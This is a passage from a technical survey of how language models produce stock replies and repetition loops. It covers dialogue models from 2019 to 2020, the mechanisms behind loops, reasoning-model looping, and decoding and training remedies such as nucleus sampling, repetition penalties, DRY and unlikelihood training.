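Three large dialogue models of 2019 and 2020 combined these remedies in different ways. The first was Microsoft's *DialoGPT*, for which Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 further on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. They removed replies in which at least 90% of the three-word sequences had occurred more than 1,000 times, which made up about 1% of the data. They also re-ranked candidate replies using Li and colleagues' second form, but generated the candidates by sampling instead of beam search,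 which gives a more varied list.

Google's Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter model described in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), did not use a mutual-information score. It drew 20 replies at random and kept the most probable. By itself, this is a weak defence against stock replies. In the email example, 20 random draws would include at least one stock reply 88% of the time, and the method would then select a stock reply. Meena's better results presumably came from using several earlier turns and predicting replies more accurately.

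The Meena team also changed how replies were evaluated. Judges marked whether each reply was sensible, and then whether it was specific to the conversation. The second mark was necessary because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70% for being sensible. The full version of Meena averaged 79% across the two marks, and people averaged 86%.

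Facebook's BlenderBot relied on its training data and a minimum reply length. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Building an Open-Domain Chatbot*, trained models of up to 9.4 billion parameters on Reddit, then on smaller sets of conversations in which paid workers displayed a personality, knowledge or empathy. They generated replies of at least 20 tokens with beam search, the method most prone to stock replies. Judges preferred conversations with this minimum to those without it by 83% to 17%. In a comparison with published Meena conversations, 75% of judges would rather have talked to BlenderBot. Since length alone had a large effect, part of BlenderBot's lead may be due to longer replies rather than better ones.

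### The same score after 2020

Dialogue research had already begun to look beyond the single reply. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a Stanford dissertation, moves from mutual information to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for how the conversation develops over later turns. Post-training now lets developers reduce dull answers directly. If human or automated raters give an empty answer a low rating, training makes it less probable, and nobody needs a formula to define genericness. The mutual-information score is still used, mostly for other purposes.

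Post-training can also make replies depend on the message. In *Maximizing mutual information between user-contexts and responses improves LLM personalization*, Nam, Li and Jaques (2026) have a model generate its own preference pairs, without human labels or an external checker. The preferred response in each pair is one the model wrote for the correct prompt (*Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, a conference version). Training on these pairs teaches the model to make its response depend on who is asking and what they asked, which is what Zhang and colleagues wanted in 2018.

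Others apply the score to each token as the model writes. Zheng and Li (2026), in *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models*, compare the model's normal prediction with one made without the most recent token:

log p(full context) + α [log p(full context) − log p(shortened context)]

Dividing by 1 + α does not change the ranking and gives Li and colleagues' formula with λ = α/(1 + α), so λ stays below 1 however large α is. Zheng and Li also exclude every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, which keeps out garbled text. This cutoff suits single tokens better than whole replies. In the email example, it would remove every reply with a probability below 0.6%, including all 180 specific ones.

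With α = 0.2, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 75.5% of school mathematics problems, up from 72.5%. The 8-billion-parameter version solved 91.1% with the best of five settings, compared with 90.7%, a difference within the margin of error. These tests measure correct answers, so they provide little evidence about dullness.

To address dullness, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, subtract from each token's raw score the score it gets when the model has no context, and combine this with a penalty on recently used tokens. They tested the two parts separately on encyclopaedia passages (with Qwen3-8B) and on trivia and mathematics questions (with a post-trained Llama 3 8B). MAUVE measures how closely a body of generated text resembles human text, from 0 to 100.

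| Method | MAUVE | Trivia correct | Mathematics correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nucleus sampling | 2.81 | 49.80% | 73.92% |
| Mutual-information term only | 1.75 | 44.93% | 74.68% |
| Repetition penalty only | 24.11 | 50.13% | 73.77% |
| Both | 14.71 | 52.93% | 76.65% |

Used alone, the mutual-information term made the passages less human-like and the trivia answers less accurate. For the passages, the repetition penalty worked better without the term. One likely reason is a side effect that Ding and colleagues point out. The formula multiplies the original scores by 1 + α, which is the same as lowering the temperature (to 0.625 at the setting they chose for encyclopaedia text), so it favours the most probable tokens even more. Another possible reason is that the term's reference scores come from a model without context. Such a model predicts how documents begin, which is a poor estimate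 of how common a word is in the middle of one. Li and colleagues' language model, by contrast, took the earlier words of the reply into account.

The combined method did best on both kinds of question, though its gain on trivia was within the margin of error for this sampling method. MAUVE rose sharply in large part because Qwen3-8B's starting score was so low. With Llama 3, the same combination at a weaker setting raised MAUVE only from 84.07 to 86.62.

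The score may be more useful for judging text than for producing it, because an evaluator can measure fluency separately. *PromptNCE* (2026) tests five ways of estimating pointwise mutual information with a language model using only prompts, and compares the estimates with values derived from human data. One intended use is assessing summaries of individuals, such as a description of what a student understands based on the code she has written. A description that would fit any student scores near zero, even if it is well written.

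## How generated text locks into repetition

Once a model has repeated a sentence, it becomes more likely to repeat it again. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, had a 750-million-parameter model continue a Wikipedia article about the Moon with greedy decoding. After one sentence about a crater's age, it wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands", and then repeated that sentence over and over. In the 100 million words of human-written Wikipedia text that the model was trained on, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

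### From one repeat to a loop

The first time a model reaches "I love", hundreds of words could follow, so "oranges" has a low probability. If the text already contains "I love oranges" when the model reaches "I love" again, that earlier sentence makes "oranges" more likely. If the model then writes "oranges", the text contains two examples of the sentence, which makes "oranges" even more likely the next time.

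Xu and colleagues measured how repetition reinforces itself by putting a sentence into the context, repeating it up to 100 times and recording the probability of every token at each repetition. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable at the second occurrence than at the first. The average probability then rose almost without interruption until it levelled off. Random strings showed the same effect, so it doesn't depend on the sentence making sense. But the probability rose faster and levelled off higher for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding and beam search select probable sentences, so they tend to produce the ones most likely to start a loop.

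The decoding method affects how hard it is to leave the loop. Greedy decoding can't leave as long as the repeated token is the most probable one at each step, even if only narrowly. Sampling has a chance to leave at every token. The sentence about the South Crater has 13 words. If each counts as one token with a probability of 0.9, sampling repeats the whole sentence only 25% of the time. At 0.99 it does so 88% of the time and produces about seven more repetitions on average. At 0.999 the average is about 76. Xu and colleagues suggest that the use of sampling explains why He and colleagues found that models recover from a bad context.

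Entering a loop and staying in it are separate problems. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model and found where each loop began. They replaced the first two tokens of each loop with other highly probable tokens and let the model continue. The share of repetitive texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling. A loop can depend on which of two almost equally probable words the model picks, although greedy decoding still produced about 40% as many repetitive texts as before the change.

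Lee and colleagues put the two problems into one formula:

probability of a long loop ≤ R × ρ^ℓ

Here R is the probability of entering a loop, ρ is the highest probability of staying in it at any one step, and ℓ is the number of steps before the text counts as repetitive. Halving R halves the limit. With ℓ = 50, lowering ρ from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts the limit from 0.61 × R to 0.08 × R. Repeating sentences ten times in the context of a Llama model, as Xu and colleagues had done with their own model, again made the probability of continuing the repetition climb quickly and then level off.

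### Human text is less probable than a loop

The best-known measurements of repetition come from Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters, the openings of web pages it hadn't seen in training. The model wrote 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also computed the perplexity of each kind of text under GPT-2.

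| Text | Ends in repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, beam of 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 0.22% | 22.73 |

The perplexity of 12.38 for human text corresponds to an average probability of about 8% per token, and the 1.48 for beam search output to about 68%. The model assigned human text a far lower probability than the repetitive output, so beam search had not overlooked more human text with an even higher probability. Holtzman and colleagues also plotted the probability of each token, which keeps dropping in human text as unexpected words come up but stays high in a loop.

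Beam search scores much better than greedy decoding in the table, partly because wider beams produce shorter texts, which leave less room for a loop. With a beam of 64 or more, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately, much like the translation models whose most probable output was empty.

Holtzman and colleagues suspect that human text is improbable because people avoid stating the obvious, a principle they take from the philosopher Paul Grice. They conclude that larger models trained in the same way are unlikely to solve the problem. However, flips of a slightly biased coin show the same gap between typical and most probable outcomes, so a theory of conversation isn't necessary to explain it.

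The most probable text is so often a loop because each repetition of a phrase makes the next repetition more probable. Holtzman and colleagues observed this feedback for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. Suppose each token in an established loop has a probability of 99%. Another 100 tokens of the loop then have a joint probability of about 37%, while 100 tokens of other text at 8% each have a joint probability of about 10⁻¹¹⁰, so a search for probable text will select the loop whenever it finds one.

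Text sampled from the full distribution contained slightly fewer loops than human text. So in texts of this length, GPT-2 rarely looped unless the decoding method favoured the most probable tokens. Arora and colleagues found more repetition in sampled text than in human text, but they studied longer texts and counted every recurring four-token sequence, not only loops.

### Two chatbots saying goodbye

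A conversation can loop even if no single reply contains any repetition. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) had two chatbots trained on film subtitles talk to each other. After the researchers supplied the opening question, "Where are you going?", the second bot answered that it was going to the restroom, and the first replied "See you later." From then on, both bots said only "See you later." In another conversation, one bot kept saying it had no idea what the other meant, and the other kept answering that the first was talking nonsense.

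These loops can occur without any rise in probability. Each bot received only the last turn or two as input. Once those turns were all "See you later", the input was the same every time, and a bot that always chooses the highest-scoring reply must give the same reply forever. The alternating loop works the same way, with two inputs instead of one.

Training on film subtitles probably made the model more likely to keep repeating "See you later." After two characters say goodbye, the next line in the file often belongs to a new scene and could be almost anything. The probability is spread over thousands of lines, so another "See you later" can be the most likely line even if its own probability is small.

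The bots already used the mutual-information score that was meant to prevent stock replies, but the score may have contributed to the loop. It favours replies that make the previous turn easy to guess, and a goodbye is a good clue that the other speaker has just said goodbye.

### Copying circuits

Most language models since GPT use a network design called the transformer. For each new token, components called attention heads retrieve information from earlier positions in the text. Some attention heads, known as induction heads, continue patterns that occurred earlier in the text.

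Suppose an email mentions "Priya Raman" and later repeats "Priya". An attention head in an early layer has recorded at each token which token came before it, so the entry for "Raman" shows that it followed "Priya". At the second "Priya", an induction head uses this record to raise the probability of "Raman". This is useful for names, quotations and computer code, but the same operation can copy an entire sentence, because each copied token leads to the match for the next one. It matches tokens by identity, not meaning, which fits the finding that even random strings reinforce themselves. Each repetition also adds another matching position, which may be why the probability of repeating the text keeps rising.

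*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies from 2025 that looked for the other parts of the network involved in repetition. Hiraoka and Inui found "repetition neurons" spread across the layers of a network. Those in the middle layers detect that a pattern has recurred, and those in higher layers strengthen the copying. Doan and colleagues found that these neurons often act on signals from induction heads. Yao and colleagues broke the network's internal activity down into separate features and found some that specifically represent repetition. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that repetition comes from several parts acting together rather than from a single faulty part.

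This research shows where in a transformer the tendency to repeat is located, but not why training produces it. It also can't account for the chatbots that kept saying goodbye, because they were recurrent networks. The way they were run is enough to explain their behaviour.

### The training text or the network

In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020) attribute repetition to a property of language itself, which is present in the text that models learn from. Some words follow many different words. "The", for instance, often comes after "of", "in", "on" and "for". They call the sum of the probabilities with which all other words lead to a word its inflow. If a word has high inflow, a text can easily return to it and start repeating the same sequence.

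They derive this for a simplified model that predicts each word only from the one before. Let B be the table of its probabilities, so that Bᵢⱼ is the probability that word j follows word i. The diagonal of Bᵏ then gives the probability of being back at the starting word after k steps. Their measure of repetition is

R = Σ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ, summed over all k ≥ 1

where tr adds up the diagonal and ζn is the average number of words that can follow a word. The exponent is 2k because a text has to go around a loop of k words twice before anything repeats. With greedy decoding, every word has just one successor. As soon as any word comes up a second time, everything after it repeats as well.

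The argument about inflow has two weaknesses. Fu and colleagues prove that high inflow raises an upper limit on R, but R itself may not rise. Their proof also assumes a model that considers only the previous word, which would give the tenth repetition of a sentence the same probability as the first. Xu and colleagues object that such a model can't represent the feedback that keeps real loops going.

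Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, directly tested how training text affects repetition. They measured repetition as the share of word pairs that duplicate an earlier pair. They sorted each of five datasets by this measure, divided it into six equal parts and trained a separate GPT-2 on each part. Within each dataset, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text. With greedy decoding, the models' output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training text.

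They also trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on two sets of instructions and answers, Alpaca and one they built from Wikipedia text.

| Further training | Repetition in that data | Repetition in the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.79% |
| Alpaca | 5.54% | 15.08% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia-based set | 9.67% | 41.63% |
| Wikipedia-based set | 10.31% | 54.10% |

The two datasets differ in more than repetition, since Alpaca consists mostly of short answers to users' requests. Li, Lan and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment by keeping the text the same and randomly blocking the network's attention to repeated phrases during training. The resulting models repeated themselves much less. The researchers conclude that repetition in the training text is the fundamental cause, and that earlier remedies worked because they penalised that repetition.

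Their results show that the training text matters, but they don't rule out the network as a cause. A model that reproduced its training data faithfully would be only as repetitive as that data, so something else must account for the tenfold increase. Greedy decoding probably accounts for much of it, since GPT-2 rarely looped when Holtzman and colleagues sampled from its full distribution. Blocking attention to repeated phrases also deprives induction heads of the examples from which they would learn to copy, so the experiment supports both explanations.

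Lee and colleagues pruned a Llama model, making it smaller by removing parts of its network, and then trained it further on Alpaca, the data that had made Llama 2 less repetitive. The share of repetitive texts still rose from 26.6% to about 63% under greedy decoding. With sampling, it rose from 5.9% to between 12.4% and 15.4%, depending on which parts they removed.

A model can also learn to loop from very few examples, and without making any error. Suppose one document in a thousand repeats a single sentence from beginning to end, and in all the others each sentence has a 1% chance of repeating the one before. The probability that a document's second sentence repeats its first is then about 1.1%. After one repetition, the probability of another is 10%, because the document is more likely to be one of the loops. After two it is 91%, and after three it is 99.9%. A model that had learned these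 proportions perfectly would show the same feedback that Xu and colleagues measured.

In September 2026, Vera Zúñiga compared 17 existing models in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. Zúñiga gave each model two random tokens, added the most probable next token, dropped the oldest, and repeated these steps, so the model only ever received two tokens. The study counted how many of 96 starts ended on a token that the model would repeat forever.

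Four small models trained on the same text collection, the Pile, gave very different results. The figure was 43.2% for Pythia and 5.2% for GPT-Neo, both transformers from the same laboratory, and 0% for RWKV and Mamba, which use other designs. Larger and smaller versions of Pythia and GPT-Neo showed the same contrast. Nearly all of them ended up most often at the newline token, but Pythia models stayed there while GPT-Neo models went on to other tokens.

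Vera Zúñiga's results show that, for this test, neither the training text nor the size of the model determines the outcome. They don't show what does, because the models also differ in how they split text into tokens, the order of their training data and other details. The results also can't refute the experiments of Li, Lan and colleagues, who changed the training text and observed the effect. It is unclear whether the test predicts loops in ordinary text, because putting just nine tokens before the starting pair can change the result almost completely.

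In the study, a Pythia model trained on the Pile with duplicate documents removed scored 42.7%, against 45.8% for the ordinary version. This comparison is less conclusive than it seems, because the reduced collection was smaller and the model went through it almost one and a half times, which brought back some of the repetition. The tokens on which the models got stuck had higher inflow than equally common tokens in only one of 13 models. This counts against Fu and colleagues' explanation, but not against the broader claim that training text matters.

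The two sides also overlap. Vera Zúñiga cites Aoyama and Wilcox, who found that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determines whether induction heads form. If so, repetition in the training text leads to repetition in the output through these heads. How strongly they act would still depend on the network and the decoding method.

### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became less common as models grew and developers trained them on better examples, but they returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. The table gives the results at temperature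 0 (greedy decoding).

| Model | Looping answers |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

The number in most of the model names is the size in billions of parameters. Within each family, smaller models looped more. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped far more often than QwQ-32B, although it had been trained on QwQ-32B's answers, a method called distillation. A perfect copy would have looped as rarely as QwQ-32B, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning, which an explanation based only on the data would miss.

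The data still seem to matter. The ordinary versions of Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-4, which don't write long chains of reasoning, hardly looped. Reasoning data often contain passages in which the writer restates the problem or starts again, and a model can get stuck in them.

Harder problems usually caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its answers to hard problems and 13% of its answers to easy ones. The Phi-4 models were the exception. They often found the answer and then kept announcing that they would present it. This happened more often on easy problems because the models solved more of those.

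Pipis and colleagues propose two ways that learning errors cause loops. In the first, the next useful step is hard to learn, while restating something is easy. Suppose the training examples take the useful step 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. If the model can't tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, it gives each of them 14%. Going back still has a probability of 30%, so it becomes the most probable choice, just as "Thanks!" did for the model that couldn't tell ten kinds of email apart.

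In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to find a way through a simple maze in which one of five paths led to the goal. With greedy decoding, the model kept moving between the start and the junction and reached the goal only 5.5% of the time. Choosing a path at random would have succeeded 20% of the time.

In the second case, the model repeats the same small error. Pipis and colleagues trained another model on examples that chose among the five paths at random, so it should have given each path a probability of 20%. Its probabilities were slightly off, and the path it rated most likely on one visit to the junction was usually still the most likely on the next. Greedy decoding therefore kept choosing the same wrong path, and the model reached the goal only 44% of the time.

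OpenThinker3-1.5B's answers contain loops that resemble both. On a problem about pairs of letters, it kept repeating that the letters in each pair are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the answer off where the loop began and had both OpenThinker3-1.5B and QwQ-32B continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 identified a useful new idea in 34 of QwQ-32B's continuations and in one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's. On a problem about divisibility, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, detected the contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times. These are single examples, and Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that the maze is much simpler than real reasoning.

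Feedback then makes either kind of loop harder to leave. When one in every thousand training examples for the maze was an endless loop, the probability of going back to the start rose towards 100% as a loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed about the same.

Raising the temperature removed most loops in all the reasoning models, but the OpenThinker3 models still wrote much longer answers than QwQ-32B. The maze results suggest that this is because randomness can get a model out of a loop without teaching it which path to take. When the model's only fault was a slight preference for some paths, a temperature of 1 shortened its routes to 29.6 steps, close to the 29.9 of a perfect learner. When the right path was hard to learn, the model still took 67.4 steps on average at the same temperature, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, even though its training examples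 had included some exploration of other paths.

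## Sampling, penalties and training against repetition

Randomness can end a loop only if the program can still draw a different token. Two common forms of sampling limit which tokens it can draw, because the least probable ones are often mistakes. *Top-k sampling* keeps the *k* most probable tokens. *Nucleus sampling*, also called top-p, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

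The table gives invented probabilities for the word after "See you", first in an ordinary message and then after a chatbot has written "See you later" several times.

| Next word | Ordinary message | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | In a loop | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| later | 50% | 59% | 53% | 93% | 95% | 100% |
| tomorrow | 20% | 24% | 21% | 3% | 3% | 0 |
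| soon | 15% | 18% | 16% | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| there | 9% | 0 | 10% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 4% | 0 | 0 | 0.6% | 0 | 0 |
| purple | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |

In the ordinary message, both methods remove "purple". Top-k also removes "there", a sensible word, because it always keeps exactly three words. Nucleus sampling varies the number of words it keeps according to their probabilities, but in the loop it keeps only one, so it behaves like greedy decoding when randomness would help.

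Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, prove that for any *p* above one half, nucleus sampling is certain to continue a loop at a given step exactly when the loop's next token has a probability of at least *p*. A loop is locked if this holds for every token in it. They repeated passages up to 200 times in the context of eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. With *p* = 0.9, 71% to 100% of the passages, depending on the model, were locked throughout the last ten repetitions. None were locked when sampling from the full distribution.

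A loop that isn't locked can still last a long time. Chen and Wang asked two models for structured text such as tables, lists and JSON (a data format), 360 times per setting. With its developers' recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped until it hit the length limit 59 times. It did so 53 times at the same temperature of 0.6 without nucleus sampling or any other cut-off, and 24 times when the temperature was also raised to 1. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 54, 40 and 0. The low temperature therefore mattered more than the cut-off. But at temperature 1 the Llama model also produced only 47% of the items requested, down from 66%, and it may also have invented more facts.

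### Penalties on reused words

The multiplicative repetition penalty lowers the raw score of every token that the text already contains. It divides positive scores by a number such as 1.15 and multiplies negative ones by it. Suppose "later" has already appeared and has a raw score of 6, and the only alternatives are the unused words "tomorrow" with 3 and "soon" with 2.5. "Later" then has a probability of 93%. The penalty reduces its score to 5.22 and its probability to 85%, which is just low enough for nucleus sampling to be able to select another word again.

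Chen and Wang note that the strength of this penalty depends on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 10 to all three scores would leave the original probabilities unchanged, but the same penalty would then cut "later" to 61%. Subtracting 6 from all three would give "later" a score of 0, and the penalty would have no effect.

A presence penalty avoids this problem by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every token already used. Subtracting 1 raises the probability at which nucleus sampling at *p* = 0.9 locks from 90% to 96.1%, but tokens in a long loop often exceed that. In ten of the eleven models, this penalty left at least 77% of the passages locked. A frequency penalty subtracts the amount again for each earlier use. Applied to the whole text, it eventually unlocked every passage, but it also increasingly penalizes words and punctuation that any long text needs. With even a weak frequency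 penalty, Llama-3.1-8B produced only 43% of the requested items, down from 66%.

Strong penalties can also garble ordinary phrases. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (June 2026), Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues reported that a multiplicative penalty of 1.30 turned the refusal "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". The penalty had made "that" less probable than "thus" because "that" was already in the text.

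Code had the same problem. Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, responded 30 times to a prompt for a long program in the language Rust. At a setting of 1.30, 22 of the programs ran to the length limit, and at least 20 of those contained invented commands, such as "writable!" instead of "writeln!". At 1.15 the code was fine, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 had no trouble even at 1.30. The test used only one programming prompt, so it doesn't establish a safe setting for other tasks.

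*N-gram blocking* is stricter. It forbids any token that would complete a sequence of *n* tokens already in the text. If *n* is 4 and a message contains "see you at ten", the program can't write "ten" after "see you at" again, even if the meeting is at ten. It has to write a different time or rephrase the sentence.

### DRY

DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") penalises a model for continuing a repeated sequence rather than for reusing a word. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed it in 2024, and several popular programs for running open models adopted it before anyone had tested it systematically.

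For each possible next token, DRY looks for the longest sequence at the end of the text that has occurred before with that token following it. If this sequence has *n* tokens, and *n* is at least 2, the usual settings subtract

0.8 × 1.75ⁿ⁻²

from the token's raw score. Take the sentence that a model kept repeating about the Moon, "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands", and count each word as one token. When the model has written "The South Crater is" for the second time, *n* is 4 and DRY subtracts 2.45 from "located". If "located" had a probability of 99.9%, it still has 98.9%. Three words later, *n* is 7 and DRY subtracts 13.1 from "southern", which takes a probability of 99.9% down to 0.2%. The word "the" carries no penalty elsewhere in the article unless it continues a copied sequence.

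Some text has to repeat, such as the labels in a table or the names in a script. DRY therefore treats line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks as *sequence breakers*. It never penalises them, and it stops matching repeated text when it reaches one.

In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (August 2026), Weidmann, Roush and colleagues reported a controlled comparison. They measured how often a new token extended a copied sequence of at least four tokens in 16,566 texts from three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on standard tests of general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

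| Method | Steps that extend a copied sequence | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 12.4% | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| Placebo | 12.1% | – | – |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% | – | – |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% | – | – |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| DRY | 6.5% | 79.1% | 92.0% |
| N-gram blocking | 4.3% | 71.4% | 81.2% |

The placebo changed scores as often as DRY but chose the tokens at random, so its failure shows that DRY works by matching sequences and not by adding noise. (Blocking sequences of four tokens, the stated setting, should have brought the last row to zero, so some detail must differ from the description.)

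The main measure is biased towards DRY because it counts almost exactly the event that DRY penalises. Human ratings are a more independent check. Raters preferred texts written with DRY for avoiding loops in 48% of comparisons, preferred texts without it in 7%, and called the rest ties. They also preferred DRY to the repetition penalty for keeping the formatting intact, by 64% to 8%.

### Loops that DRY misses

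In October 2026, Chen and Wang showed that the breakers also keep the penalty low for some loops. In a JSON record such as "city": "Rome", nearly every word has a quotation mark beside it. The match restarts at zero after each quotation mark, so repeating the record doesn't increase the penalty. If the longest stretch without a breaker has *g* tokens, the penalty never exceeds 0.8 × 1.75ᵍ⁻³. This limit is 4.3 for *g* = 6 and 13.1 for *g* = 8.

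To test this, they inserted a colon after every *g* tokens of ordinary sentences and repeated the result. Of the passages that locked under nucleus sampling alone, 61% stayed locked with DRY at *g* = 6, but only 0.2% did at *g* = 8. With semicolons, which aren't breakers, none stayed locked. When six models wrote freely with DRY on, all 199 loops that occurred had a *g* of 7 or less.

Their remedy counts repetitions instead of measuring how long they are. If the same token has followed the last 24 tokens *c* times before, and *c* is at least 2, the program subtracts 0.8 × 3ᶜ⁻² from that token's score. The penalty is 0.8 after two earlier occurrences, 7.2 after four and 21.6 after five, with or without breakers. They tried it on 1,800 structured texts from five models.

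| Method | Texts with a loop | Loops that reached the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 348 | 319 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 |
| DRY and count term | 34 | 0 |

They also found a drawback that the August study had missed. DRY lowered Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, from 83.0% to 68.8%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 50.2% to 38.8%. On GSM8K, their scores fell by 2.5 and 5.1 points, respectively. Mathematical working constantly reuses expressions, and DRY penalises even short copies. In one solution, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. With the count term alone, all four scores stayed within a point of the originals.

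The August study tested a much larger model on the easier of the two tests, and its version of DRY looked back only 1,024 tokens instead of 4,096. The shorter range explains at most part of the difference, because when Chen and Wang used it, Qwen3-4B regained 5 points on MATH-500 but remained 9.2 points below its original score.

DRY also causes failures when the user wants repetition. On tasks such as copying a sentence five times or writing a chorus after every verse, the success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%. Some copies contained extra spaces, which made them different enough to escape the penalty.

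### Deleting the loop from memory

A transformer's key-value cache stores the numbers that its attention heads need from each earlier token. In a loop, the cache fills up with copies of the same passage, which the heads then copy again. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a method that checks for signs of a loop, such as a shrinking vocabulary and a series of very confident predictions. If the signs persist, the method deletes the repeated passage from the cache but keeps the opening instructions, a sparse sample of the older text and some of the recent text.

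On prompts designed to cause loops, two models with 1 to 2 billion parameters looped in 93.5% to 100% of texts under greedy decoding. LoopGuard cut this to between 1.3% and 2.7%. However, a text counted as a loop only if it ran almost to the limit of 2,500 tokens, so the figures leave out loops that ended earlier. LoopGuard usually intervened three to five times per text, which suggests that the models often started to loop again.

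### Unlikelihood training

All of these methods leave the model's parameters unchanged. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, changed the training instead. They added a term to the loss that penalises the model for giving a high probability to tokens it should avoid:

loss = −log p(right token) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum covers every unwanted token c, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In the basic version, the unwanted tokens are all those that already appear in the text, except the correct next token.

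Suppose the next word in the human text is "soon". The model gives it a probability of 20%, but gives 50% to "later", which has already appeared. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. With α = 1, the added term is −ln(1 − 0.5) = 0.69, for a total of 2.30. If the model moves 40 percentage points from "later" to other words that haven't appeared, the ordinary loss stays the same, but the added term falls to −ln(1 − 0.1) = 0.11.

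This version learns only from human text, where loops hardly ever occur. A second version has the model write its own continuations and penalises each token that belongs to a repeated sequence. Fewer than 1,500 of these training steps substantially reduced repetition. Welleck and colleagues report that perplexity stayed about the same. They also report that human raters preferred the new models' beam search output to ordinary models' output from nucleus sampling or beam search with n-gram blocking.

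The method does distort the model's probabilities. Suppose people reuse a certain word 30% of the time in some context, and it is the only unwanted token there. With α = 1, the probability that minimises the new loss is

0.3 / (0.3 + 2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.18

so the model learns to repeat the word less often than people do. The stable perplexity suggests that such distortions were small overall.

In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Li, Roller and colleagues used separate penalties for repetition within a reply and for copying from the earlier conversation or background text. All the models in the table used greedy decoding.

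| Task | What the figure measures | People | Ordinary training | With the matching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with an assigned persona | Repetition within the reply | 0.04% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| Long answers to questions | Repetition within the answer | 1.0% | 61.7% | 5.5% |
| Chat about Wikipedia articles | Copying from the context | 16.0% | 44.1% | 22.9% |

Reducing one fault can make another worse. In the chats about Wikipedia, the penalty on copying raised repetition within replies from 1.4% to 3.7%.

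A third penalty targeted words that the model used more often than people do, so it is relevant to stock replies as well as loops. It reduced the use of common words by 9 percentage points, to the human level, and raters preferred the resulting chatbot for a long conversation.

The same loss can discourage contradictions. A penalty on repeated words can't catch a speaker who says "I have two dogs" and later says "I've never had a pet". Li and colleagues took pairs of sentences that people had labelled as consistent or contradictory. They trained the model normally on the consistent pairs and penalised every token of the second sentence in the contradictory ones. They report that this made the model more consistent. The method needs labelled examples, whereas a program can detect repetition without them.

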